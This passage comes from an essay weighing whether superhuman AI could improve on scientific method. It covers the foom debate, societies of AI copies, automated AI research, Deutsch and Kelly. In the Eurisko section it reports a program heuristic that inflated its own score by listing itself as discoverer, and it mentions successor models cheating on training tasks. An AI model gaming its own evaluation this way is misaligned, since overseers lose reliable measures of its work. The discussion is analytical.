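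Strevens thinks the rule is unreasonable from an individual's point of view, because it excludes considerations that may well bear on the truth. He thinks this helps explain why people took so long to adopt the rule. Its great advantage is that it leaves ambitious people only one way to win an argument, so they put years of tedious work into measurements they would otherwise never have made.

If Strevens is right, step 3 needs rewriting, because people could have acquired a much better public method without reasoning any better themselves. His account also complicates Yudkowsky's idea that a more reliable reasoner could do without much of science. The iron rule helps only when many people follow it. So a mind that looked for better methods by inspecting its own reasoning might reject such a rule, because to a single thinker it looks like discarding evidence.

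### Kasparov against the World

People who doubt that societies have any special power can point to how badly humans pool their thinking. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game that Microsoft hosted in 1999 between Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, and a team that anyone could join, which chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky concludes that beating a thousand brains working in parallel does not take a thousand brains' worth of processing. He thinks this is because speech carries too little information between people.

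The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Every player on the World team was weaker than Kasparov, and most were much weaker. Yet Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning. In an earlier game of this kind, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten the World.

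Nielsen attributes the difference mainly to organisation. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the World's four official advisers, collected ideas from the public forum and from strong players elsewhere. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so people didn't waste time on moves somebody had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World played her recommendation every time. Kasparov would normally have beaten Krush easily, and Nielsen concludes that the team played better than any of its members could have.

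One game can't prove this, especially such an unusual one. Chess players who commented on Nielsen's essay pointed out that a slow pace removes much of Kasparov's advantage, because opponents can consult books and move the pieces around while they think. Some also thought that a few strong players had done the work and the crowd had followed them. Kasparov had advisers and chess software, and he could read his opponents' discussions on the forum.

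The World made its fatal mistake at move 54. Krush and others on the forum recommended the move, and the World followed them, although another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had proposed one that would have saved the game. Coordination had let the World play so well, but here it meant that one misjudgement decided the result. Physics Today's *Reinventing Discovery*, a review of Nielsen's later book, instead blames the 51st move, which the World chose after someone had compromised the voting system. But Microsoft denied that cheating had affected that vote, and later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after move 51.

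Both readings can be true. Crowds with nobody in Krush's role can do very badly. Crivello mentions a video game that 1.2 million people, playing together over the internet, took 394 hours to finish, when one child could have finished it in about 25. With good organisation, a group can do better than its best member. This suggests that machines could gain from better ways of pooling thought, and software that exchanges information quickly might be well placed to do so.

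### A society of copies

The most direct reply to Chiang and Chollet is that an AI system could be a society. Nobody can duplicate a gifted physicist, but Crivello says that once one machine with the right abilities exists, people could switch on a million more. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz (2017) agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks that simulating even average humans, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would speed up discovery. Hall's proposal to emulate the scientific community depends on the same possibility. Evans and colleagues themselves describe AI agents that split into copies, divide a task among them, and recombine the results. So the social view of how intelligence grows can be right even if a machine could form its own society.

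Copies would be much better than people at passing on what they know. Each human has to start from nothing, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that students who don't go on to a doctorate typically learn no mathematics from after 1900. Copying a file also loses no information, and accuracy matters a good deal, at least in theory. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a simulation of brains and culture evolving together, in which populations that began with little learning from others started to accumulate culture only if that learning was almost perfectly accurate. Populations that already relied on social learning needed only somewhat over 85% accuracy.

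Copies lack independence. Suppose eleven people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will then be right about 92% of the time. Eleven identical copies that reason in the same way from the same evidence will all give the same answer. Their agreement may look like confirmation, but their majority will be right only 70% of the time, and so will a majority of a million copies.

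Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on Reinventing Discovery* (2016), a reader's notes on Nielsen's book, asks whether ten copies of Krush would have played worse than ten different players of her strength. In much of chess they might not have, because players have to examine a huge number of possible continuations, and ten copies could share them out. But a large part of the World's strength came from differences in what its members knew. In an earlier coaching session, Krush had analysed the kind of position that arose from her tenth move, and other players had studied other positions. Ten copies of Krush would all have studied the same positions.

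The same distinction applies to research. Copies could divide up a long calculation, a search through a million chemical compounds or the checking of a proof. They would be much less useful for finding a mistake they all make, and finding such mistakes is a large part of what better methods are for.

This may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because people are near-copies too. Yudkowsky himself says that all humans have almost the same brain. The diversity that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues value consists of differences in beliefs, skills and assumptions, which people acquire by learning different things. Machines could acquire them the same way. Developers could train copies on different evidence, give them different problems, or mix systems from different companies.

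But keeping the copies different means giving up some of the advantage of sharing knowledge instantly. If every copy immediately receives whatever the others have learned, they will soon be alike again. They would have to work apart for long enough to develop their own ideas, and would then face some of the misunderstandings that slow people down. They would also need a reason to criticise one another. Human scientists often find faults in a theory because they dislike it or want to replace it with their own. Copies with a single shared goal might be more honest with each other but less inclined to look for faults, unless someone rewarded them for finding some. None of this seems impossible to arrange, but it would take deliberate design as well as more copies.

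A society of copies would also have to replace many people besides scientists. Foresight Institute's *The software of civilization* points out that no single person or machine has ever done a significant part of civilisation's total cognitive work, and calls the research laboratory Thomas Edison's biggest invention. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that improving AI amounts to advancing the whole economy, because the work draws on all of it. Yudkowsky replies that a mind able to design its own proteins, and through them its own biological machinery, would need little from the human economy. Until then, it would need people to build its chips and supply its electricity. De Vries thinks Chiang is wrong to picture AI developing in isolation, since today's systems learn from human society and researchers improve them within it.

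### Who would be doing the improving

If the view is right, step 5 of the argument should be about societies rather than individual minds. A society that included superhuman minds might find better methods than present science, but the historical record wouldn't show what one such mind would do on its own. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 5* makes a similar distinction. It describes the stock of scientific knowledge as improving itself and the population as what that knowledge runs on, and it calls it debatable whether individual scientists improve themselves in this sense.

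Even if only societies improve their methods, that improvement need not stop. Chiang's shared tools help people make better tools. Chollet thinks the resulting progress is only linear, but Boaz thinks it has been accelerating for the reason Chiang gives. There could also be methods beyond those of present science, since a rule like Strevens's could have successors that no human society has tried.

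If only societies improve their methods, whether AI would improve faster than people can follow depends on who belongs to the society. If people run the laboratories, build the chips and do some of the criticism, they will set the pace at many points and see much of what happens. If copies of AI systems do nearly all of this work, the society could be as fast, and as hard for people to follow, as the single mind that Chiang thought implausible.

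## The case that history is a poor guide because the brain never changed

Whether individuals or societies deserve the credit for science, they produced it with the same kind of brain people had before science began. A baby from ten thousand years ago, brought up today, could probably learn to run a clinical trial. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the history of science a bad basis for predicting what machines will do, because a machine could change its own brain, the one part that people never changed. If he is right, history is as poor a basis for forecasting slow progress as it is for forecasting fast progress.

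### A loop that history never closed

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) grants that people improve themselves to a limited extent. They learn and practise, and their discoveries help them make more discoveries. But discoveries come from the brain, and nobody has rewritten that. Hanson disputed this argument with him on a blog in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" imitates the sound of something catching fire all at once.)

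Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" sorts the causes of progress into levels. Natural selection built the brain, the brain produces methods and knowledge, and people use these to build things such as bridges. Better methods lead to more knowledge, and knowledge sometimes leads to better methods, but people never used what they learned to redesign the brain. Yudkowsky allows that humans may have evolved a little in the last ten thousand years, though not nearly enough to change the brain's basic design.

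An AI could rewrite the programs it thinks with. Suppose someone asks it to write a better procedure for storing and retrieving memories, an ordinary programming task like writing a chess program. If the AI's own memory uses the old procedure, it can install the new one in itself and use it on its next task. Humans have never been able to do this, and Yudkowsky stresses the difference: "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry."

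Yudkowsky thinks people underrate the brain's contribution because they can't observe it. A physicist can explain how a theorem helped her, but she doesn't know how her brain stored it, or how much better she would do if her brain stored things slightly differently. One has to compare species to see what the brain contributes. Humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, and Yudkowsky thinks they get far more than four times the practical benefit, a gap that teaching chimpanzees experimental design would not close.

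That is good evidence that changes in a mind's machinery can matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence that a mind could find such changes itself, since natural selection produced these over millions of years without understanding anything.

Several commenters on the blog denied that the brain had stayed the same. One pointed out that people born blind who read Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the rules by which the brain rewires itself, which are the same in everyone. Another argued that intelligence has always shaped the next generation's brains, because people choose their mates. Yudkowsky replied that nobody ever chose a mate for a slight mutation in the visual cortex that might make a useful mutation possible later, so mate choice has no more foresight than the rest of evolution.

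A professional programmer asked how the AI would know that its new memory was better. The new procedure might store more but retrieve it more slowly, or give better answers after a longer wait. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to know what it used its memory for and to judge the trade-off accordingly. He conceded that without such knowledge, human programmers would have to do most of the work.

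### What the precedent can still show

Yudkowsky uses history in two ways that seem to conflict. He answers Chollet by pointing out that humanity taught itself to reason without help from aliens. But he is impatient with people who say that humanity is already improving itself recursively, and suspects that some of them just like the sound of the phrase.

He can hold both views if he takes history as proof that minds can improve their methods, but not as a measure of how fast they can do it. Someone who has walked from London to Edinburgh has shown that the journey can be made over land. His twenty miles a day are no guide to how fast a train would go, and his walk doesn't show that anyone has laid the track. Similarly, the many centuries people took to improve their methods are no reason to expect a machine to take as long. The speed-up of the last few centuries also doesn't mean that a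 machine's progress would speed up.

Yudkowsky does not always keep to this limit. In the 2008 debate he argues that once an AI's output feeds back into its machinery, progress should either stall or explode, and that anything in between would require an improbable coincidence. But we can't learn from unchanged brains how hard it is to improve a mind, or whether each improvement makes the next one harder. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's claim was convincing only if nothing in the process slowed progress down.

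In his later, more careful work, Yudkowsky lists cases in which effort led to very different rates of progress. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to look steadily further ahead, while Intel's chips improved faster than its spending on them grew. He concludes that no single law of growth covers all these cases, and that forecasters should not just pick the case that looks most like AI. He would rather work out what caused each rate and build a model that fits them all.

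### Hanson's replies

Hanson doesn't see why only changes to "mental architecture" should count as recursive. Many important innovations, he says, let people change something they had previously had to accept. Farming, for example, let them alter the plants and animals they lived on. Each new thing that people can deliberately change also gives them more ways to improve everything else.

Hanson adds that such innovations have almost never raised the rate of growth for long. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he describes tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes these tools form a circle and improve one another very quickly, but such "storms" usually run out soon. He counts no more than three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on how fast the world economy grows. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by someone who sides with Yudkowsky, quotes Hanson's later explanation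 that a typical innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. Hanson does expect another such change, probably within a few centuries, but he expects the transition to take about a decade and does not think one small team would get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thinks that if any small team could take off by improving its own tools, this one should have. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern computers would have saved the team, because a tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come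 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's answer is that a mouse is "insufficiently recursive". It makes people slightly better at some tasks, but it cannot design a better mouse, and the hard thinking still goes on in an unchanged brain. He put the advantage of a computer at about 10%. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he says, things might have gone differently. Hanson found it hard to believe that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky explained that he meant only the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools. (A commenter who had worked in an office thought the computers had made it less productive. The staff used them to produce many approximate answers and then chose one for political reasons.)

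Engelbart's failure is a good reason to doubt that a clever set of tools will take off by itself. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the minds using the tools improved too, because his team didn't improve those minds.

Hanson still objects, more broadly, that Yudkowsky has not tested his new ideas on familiar cases. Where he can, Hanson relies on ideas from fields such as growth economics, which hundreds of researchers have spent decades checking against data and each other. He does not demand proof, but he says the strangeness of the subject is no excuse for skipping such checks. Yudkowsky replies that a category can pass every such test and still leave out what matters. He says applying the old trends to an AI that rewrites itself is like predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere.

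Economists can't have measured the effect of redesigning the brain, because nobody has redesigned one. So we should distrust the old growth rates once the machinery that does the thinking starts to change. But this lack of evidence doesn't justify Yudkowsky's guess that progress would be explosive.

### Thinking with paper and instruments

Some of Hanson's readers thought that both men defined the mind too narrowly. They argued that people think with brains full of language and culture, and with paper, instruments and computers, which do a larger share of the thinking in every generation. If machinery means whatever carries out the thinking, then an accountant's machinery includes her spreadsheet, and people have been changing their machinery since they first made marks on clay.

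On this view, the history of computing already contains the loop that Yudkowsky thinks is missing, because engineers have long used computers to design faster computers. The trend in chip speeds therefore shows what happens when computers help to improve computers. Yudkowsky admits that nobody could design a chip with two billion transistors without a computer's help.

The objection weakens his claim that the loop would be entirely new, but the unchanged brain may still have limited how fast progress could go. If a tenth of the work of designing a chip has to happen in an engineer's head, the job would go only ten times as fast even if computers did the rest instantly. Paper took over some of the work of remembering, and calculators took over arithmetic, but until recently only a brain could decide which question to ask or notice that an answer made no sense. A machine that could do those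 things as well would remove a limit that no earlier tool removed. Progress might then be limited by something else, such as the time an experiment takes.

### Eurisko

Eurisko, Lenat's program from around 1980, is the closest thing to a historical test of Yudkowsky's loop. It began well and then stalled. In 2008, Yudkowsky called it possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, though he said he had not searched exhaustively.

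Eurisko applied heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". Some heuristics proposed new ones and could work on any rule in the program, including themselves. From the rule about extreme cases, for instance, it produced "investigate cases close to extremes". Most small changes to a computer program break it, so Lenat spent most of his effort on a language for writing heuristics in which a changed rule would often still do something sensible.

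He tried the program on several subjects, including computer chip design, but it became famous for playing a science-fiction war game called Traveller. In the tournament version, each player designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles and revised its rules according to the results. In 1981 Lenat won the tournament with the fleet it had produced, which consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet that blew up its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow down the others.

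After every twelve hours or so of running time, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won without the other.

One heuristic that Lenat's program created soon had almost the highest possible score, and at first he couldn't see why. Whenever another rule found something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could alter almost any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it. This is a problem for self-improvement in general, because a program that can rewrite how it judges its own improvements can raise its scores without getting any better.

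Eurisko's improvements to itself eventually stopped leading to further improvements. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked insight, meaning the abstract understanding that lets people ignore most possibilities and go straight to the promising ones. Its changes to itself were either blind or the product of a simple rule. Lenat thought the program knew too little about the world. In his view, people learn at the edges of what they already know, so a program that starts with almost no knowledge soon has nothing to build on. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts and rules by hand.

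Yudkowsky called Cyc a waste of Lenat's life, because stored sentences have no meaning in a program that lacks the machinery to use them. Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible. Today's language models suggest that each side was partly right. The models needed an enormous amount of knowledge, as Lenat expected, but they got it through a general procedure for learning from text rather than from people typing it in.

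Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko shows that being able to edit its own rules isn't enough for a program to achieve rapid self-improvement. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable program would also fail, because Eurisko couldn't distinguish its good rules from its bad ones without Lenat's help.

### What today's systems can reach

Eurisko could inspect and edit nearly everything that drove its behaviour, but it lacked the knowledge to do this well. Today's AI systems have vastly more knowledge, but they can't understand how they themselves work. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and readable, but most of what the model can do depends on its weights, an enormous collection of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Researchers have identified some of the concepts and small circuits in these numbers, but not nearly enough to redesign a model by hand. The model has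 no special insight into its weights either, just as a neurologist can't feel which of her neurons are firing.

An AI system that works on AI has to proceed much as human researchers do. It can write code, choose training data, adjust settings, start a training run and keep the changes that raise the test scores. It might notice that it loses track of long tasks and suspect that it needs a better working memory. But it can't find that memory in its weights and enlarge it. It has to try a different design or different training and see whether the next model does better.

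Breeding is a closer comparison than brain surgery. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether people who altered the genes that build the brain would count as closing the loop. He thought the returns would come slowly, because nobody understands how genes affect the brain and each generation takes eighteen years to grow up. He said a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society but would not be an intelligence explosion. AI developers understand about as little of how their changes work, but they can produce a new generation of models in months.

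### Whether automated research deserves the name

By 2025 people had begun to use "recursive self-improvement" for any use of AI to automate AI research. OpenAI, for example, aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that he had meant only a program that understands its own reasoning procedure and rewrites it while running. In their view, automated research by a system that can't interpret its own weights is a different process, and people shouldn't apply the old conclusions to it.

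The objectors expect self-improvement through training to be slower, since every change has to be trained and tested. They also think it could go wrong in other ways. A program that understood itself might know how its goals were stored and preserve them while it changed everything else. A system that trains a successor it doesn't understand has the same trouble controlling it that people have, so the goals might drift a little further with each generation. A cleverer successor might also find ways to cheat on the training tasks its predecessor set. The objectors still expect automated research to speed up progress a great deal and to end in disaster by default.

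Others prefer to keep the term and add an adjective. One proposal is to call it "introspective" when a system alters its own thinking from within, and "extrospective" when AI systems do the kinds of research that people now do. The difference matters for safety because extrospective research leaves code, experiments and results that people can inspect, while an introspective change might happen entirely inside the system that makes it.

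The usual definition, improvement that also raises the ability to improve further, supports the broader use. It requires each model to be better at AI research than the last, but not to understand itself. The word "self" fits less well, because the model that does the research is often not the one that benefits. Such cases count as self-improvement for the whole line of models, but not for a single model.

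The wording could affect what a rule covers. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the risks of recursive self-improvement might justify laws or company policies to restrict it, such as a monthly limit on capability gains. A rule that covered only programs that rewrite themselves would leave out most of what AI companies are trying to automate.

If researchers learn to read a model's weights, AI systems could use the same techniques on themselves, perhaps by examining millions of small circuits and adjusting each one. Some people worry that work meant to make AI easier to understand could also help AI rewrite itself. A sceptic replied that progress now comes from more computing power and from experiments, and asked why anyone should expect direct editing to work better.

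As long as that remains true, the history of science is a better guide to automated AI research than Yudkowsky's 2008 argument suggests. The researchers, human or not, are studying something they don't understand, so they have to change one thing at a time, measure the result and allow for chance, as physiologists have done for centuries. The difference is that a successful experiment in AI research can make the next automated researcher more intelligent, which no experiment in physiology has done for the next physiologist.

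## The case that little remains to be found above science

Changing one thing at a time, measuring the result and allowing for chance may be close to the best method any mind could use. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that anyone could understand, so a superhuman mind would only do the same kind of thinking faster. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that scientists spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which better thinking can't replace. The two arguments don't depend on each other.

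### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch made his case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that a brain can fall short only in speed and memory, and that people can make up for both with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper.

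He explains why in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview. A brain is a universal computer in the sense that Hall borrowed for his theory of learning, so it can run any program that another machine can, given enough time and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. If a mind needs some special part to grasp a concept, an artificial device that sends the same signals can replace that part. Suitably equipped people and intelligent machines can therefore grasp the same ideas.

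Deutsch takes his view of how knowledge grows from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that people run into a problem, guess at a solution, and then look for what is wrong with the guess, rather than extracting theories from data. For example, a mechanic guesses that a car won't start because its battery is flat. She switches on the headlights, sees that they are bright, and drops the guess. If they had been dim, she would have kept it for the time being, since no test proves a theory for good. Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* quote Deutsch as saying that the main use of experience is to choose between theories people have already guessed.

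If all knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, there is no other way for a superhuman mind to discover. But "conjecture and criticism" covers many methods. Random assignment and blinding are ways of criticising a guess, and for most of history people used neither. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast from 2023, Deutsch says that people in the Enlightenment discovered what Popper called "traditions of criticism", and that exponential progress followed. So he accepts that people once found a much better way of criticising ideas. His argument counts against a procedure with no human counterpart, but it leaves room for people or machines to find another practice of the same kind.

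Popper also left it to psychologists to explain where good guesses come from. A mind whose first guess was usually right would still conjecture and criticise, but it would need far fewer experiments than we do.

Deutsch's step from computing to explaining is also weaker than it looks. In the 2023 dialogue, he tells the psychologist Steven Pinker that a universal computer can run any program but comes with almost none of them, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program one wants. Similarly, a brain might be able to follow every explanation and still have no way of arriving at most of them.

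### Equal reach and unequal efficiency

Even if people and machines can reach the same ideas, they may differ enormously in how much work it takes. Suppose two clerks look up names in an alphabetical list of a million. One reads from the top and checks about 500,000 names on average. The other checks the middle name, sees which half the name must be in, and repeats this with that half, which takes at most 20 checks.

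Both clerks can find any name on the list, so their reach is the same. The slow clerk could keep up by reading 25,000 times as fast. But with a billion names, he would need about 500 million looks and his colleague about thirty, so he would have to read nearly 17 million times as fast. The advantage of a better method can therefore grow with the size of the problem, while the advantage of a fixed increase in speed stays the same.

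Deutsch could answer that the slow clerk can learn the trick. This good answer also matters for how dangerous a superhuman mind would be. If people can learn whatever methods a machine discovers, those methods need not remain a mystery to them. Hall takes the same view.

Deutsch's account of what people can understand leaves out how long learning takes. He mentions a man who has often said he would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about the man's brain stops him, but Deutsch thinks he will never want it enough to do the work. Patel asked whether the 21% to 24% of American adults who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, some of whom could not total a bank deposit slip, could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, though they might first have to learn much of the culture around it. That may be true, but the people who have to decide whether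 to trust a machine's new method will have months or years, and perhaps much less.

Memory is also a problem. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind: "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity." Another commenter distinguishes computing a result from understanding it. In kindergarten, he says, he could have learned to move the symbols of Boolean logic around without any idea why he was doing it. He grants that he might come to understand anything if engineers slowly added hardware to his brain, but says he still couldn't explain it to the person he is now.

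So Deutsch gives a fairly strong reason to doubt that a machine would discover truths that people never could. He gives a much weaker reason to think that unaided people could keep up with such a machine, and almost no reason to think that present methods are close to the most efficient.

### An ideal that no computer can run

Deutsch and Yudkowsky would disagree about how to measure how inefficient people are. Yudkowsky thinks of learning as shifting probability between hypotheses. This approach is called Bayesianism, and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* lists it among the beliefs that Deutsch's book can dissolve. In Yudkowsky's view, people can be compared with an ideal that Solomonoff defined.

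Solomonoff induction starts with every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. A program of n bits gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. The method then gives each possible next observation a probability proportional to the total weight of the programs that predict it. When the next observation arrives, the method discards the programs that got it wrong and repeats the process.

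If the true pattern contains no randomness and a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence, produces it, the ideal reasoner will make at most 1,000 mistakes, however many predictions it makes. That program starts with a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. Each wrong vote eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight, so after 1,000 wrong votes at most 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be left. The true program is never eliminated, so it would hold all of that weight, and every later prediction would be correct.

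No computer can do this, because some programs run for ever without printing their next symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Setting a time limit for each program solves that problem, but there are still too many programs to try. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, a length barely enough to store a dozen letters of text, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need some 40,000 years. Any usable method has to ignore nearly all the possible programs, and Solomonoff's definition doesn't specify which ones.

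The weights also depend on the programming language, because a pattern that takes ten lines in one language may take one line in another. With enough data this stops mattering, but with little data it can decide which theory gets the most weight.

The no-free-lunch theorems that Chollet appealed to seem to support the opposite conclusion, since they show that on average no method beats chance. The mathematicians David Wolpert and William Macready made them well known in the 1990s. Three coin tosses illustrate how they work. Suppose someone has seen the first two tosses and has to predict the third. Predicting that the last result will repeat succeeds in four of the eight possible sequences: HHH, HTT, THH and TTT. The opposite rule succeeds in the other four. Every rule gets half of them right, because each pair of first tosses is followed by heads in one sequence and by tails in another.

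But that result depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. Suppose that in some world HHH and TTT each come up a quarter of the time, and the other six share the remaining half. Because of this one regularity, predicting a repeat is right two times in three, twice as often as predicting a change.

The theorems therefore can't show that little remains to be found above science. Anyone who thinks that science works has already assumed that our world has regularities, and other methods might exploit them better. The theorems do rule out a method that would be best whatever the world was like.

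### Kelly on thinkism

Solomonoff induction is a standard for what to believe once the data are in, and it doesn't cover how to collect them. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that collecting data takes most of the time. He calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", which he first criticized in a 2008 blog post and again in a 2017 essay.

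He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading all the literature and thinking about it. The literature doesn't contain the answer, and finding it would take a great many experiments, many with contradictory results. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

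In his view, simulation doesn't solve the problem. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and researchers can find out whether the missing part mattered only by comparing the simulation with the real thing, which still runs at its own pace. A computer model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

Deutsch and Pinker both agree with much of this. In Walker, Pinker says that the world limits how quickly anyone can learn, and gives the example of how long it takes to run a randomised trial. Deutsch thinks that runaway self-improvement is among the least plausible parts of the case for doom, because a machine would have to do experiments to improve its hardware. (Experiments on software are different, since many of them can run as fast as the computer does.)

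Kelly claims less than people sometimes say he does. He has no doubt that AI will speed up science considerably, partly by asking questions no human would ask. He asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence, but he also expects people to invent "whole new modes of thinking that do not exist in nature", perhaps including one useful only for statistics. So he seems to accept that methods better than ours exist, but he denies that they would bring instant results.

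The longest reply, *Think Twice* (2013), says a superhuman mind could get more from experiments by running them faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. Robots can already carry out 1,536 chemical tests at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. *Think Twice* answers Kelly's point about simulation with the example of engineers, who design bridges without modelling the atoms. They can rely on a simple rule once they have checked it against reality, and most of what they leave out doesn't matter.

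*Think Twice* also gives historical cases in which people had the means to invent something but didn't think of it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. People were grinding lenses 2,700 years ago but didn't build a microscope until modern times. These are fair examples of a shortage of thought, but they are easier to spot in hindsight, and nobody can say how many other ideas looked as promising and would have failed.

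The Second World War is a less convincing example. *Think Twice* credits six years of war with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. But engineers had working radar before the war, and physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The war shows how quickly people with enough money can turn known science into machines, but it is poor evidence of how quickly they can discover the science.

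### How much a falling apple can reveal

*That Alien Message*, a story by Yudkowsky, presents the most extreme form of the idea that a better thinker needs less data, and it gives enough detail to check that idea. In the story, humans see stars brighten and dim, one every second, in a pattern that encodes about 4.2 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. The pattern forms a kind of picture with 256 rows. The humans then have ten years to think before the next picture comes.

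They compare theories by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and seeing how well the students' ideas predict the other 224, which is a good way to catch theories that merely fit the data. Under the two theories that survive, the picture is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second picture support the five-dimensional theory over every leading version of the grid theory.

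This part of the story goes against Kelly's argument, because good thinking had already narrowed the choice to a few theories, and a small amount of new data could then decide between them. But the rest of the story partly supports Kelly. The third picture forces a major correction, the fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as everyone expected, so more pictures of the same kind have stopped helping. Although the humans think for half a billion years of their own time, they still depend on other people's experiments. They learn the rest by getting onto the aliens' internet and reading their physics papers, and then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some chemicals.

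Yudkowsky also makes the task easier for the humans than it had to be. The alien physics is simple enough to guess from pictures, and the humans' first machines work after being tested only in simulation. That is fair in a story, but Kelly would dispute both assumptions about the real world.

The story leads up to Yudkowsky's claim that three frames of a falling apple would suggest general relativity to a superintelligence. Each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 8,000 well-chosen bits would be enough to pick one theory out of all those that fit in a thousand characters. Three webcam frames contain millions of bits, so there are enough of them. But he notes that a bit can't convey anything about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

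Most of the bits in a video of a falling apple are no help in working out the laws of gravity. titotal works through the problem in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. If two ordinary apples were half a metre apart, gravity would move them only about a billionth of a metre towards each other in ten seconds, and the slightest breeze would move them far more. A webcam would show the two apples falling side by side at the same rate, which looks like evidence that objects don't attract each other. To measure that attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

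The frames would also fit other explanations, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from the fact that a person in a closed room can't tell such acceleration from gravity, so the spaceship explanation might well lead a superintelligence toward his theory. The superintelligence still couldn't tell which explanation was true. Frames after the first few add almost nothing. titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass in the post's illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

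Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would be considering general relativity as one hypothesis. A commenter defends him by arguing that Einstein's theory might be as simple as Newton's, or simpler, to a mind that had spent lifetimes on the geometry of curved space. titotal thinks Newton's is plainly shorter. The answer again depends on the programming language. Einstein's equation takes one line if the mathematics of curved space is built into the language, and pages if it isn't. Three frames of an apple contain too little relevant evidence to settle the matter.

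*Think Twice* makes a similar claim using a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, which half the people in one study recognised. The picture contains about 168 bits, and picking one face out of 4,096 familiar ones takes only 12. But these people already knew what Napoleon looked like, and somebody who had never seen him could not have learned his face from the picture. Prior knowledge can let people infer a lot from a little evidence, but someone had to collect that knowledge at some point.

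### The cost of telling two coins apart

For simple problems, we can calculate exactly how much work a better method can save. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 60% of the time. Someone has to decide which, and accepts a 1% risk of error whether the coin is fair or biased.

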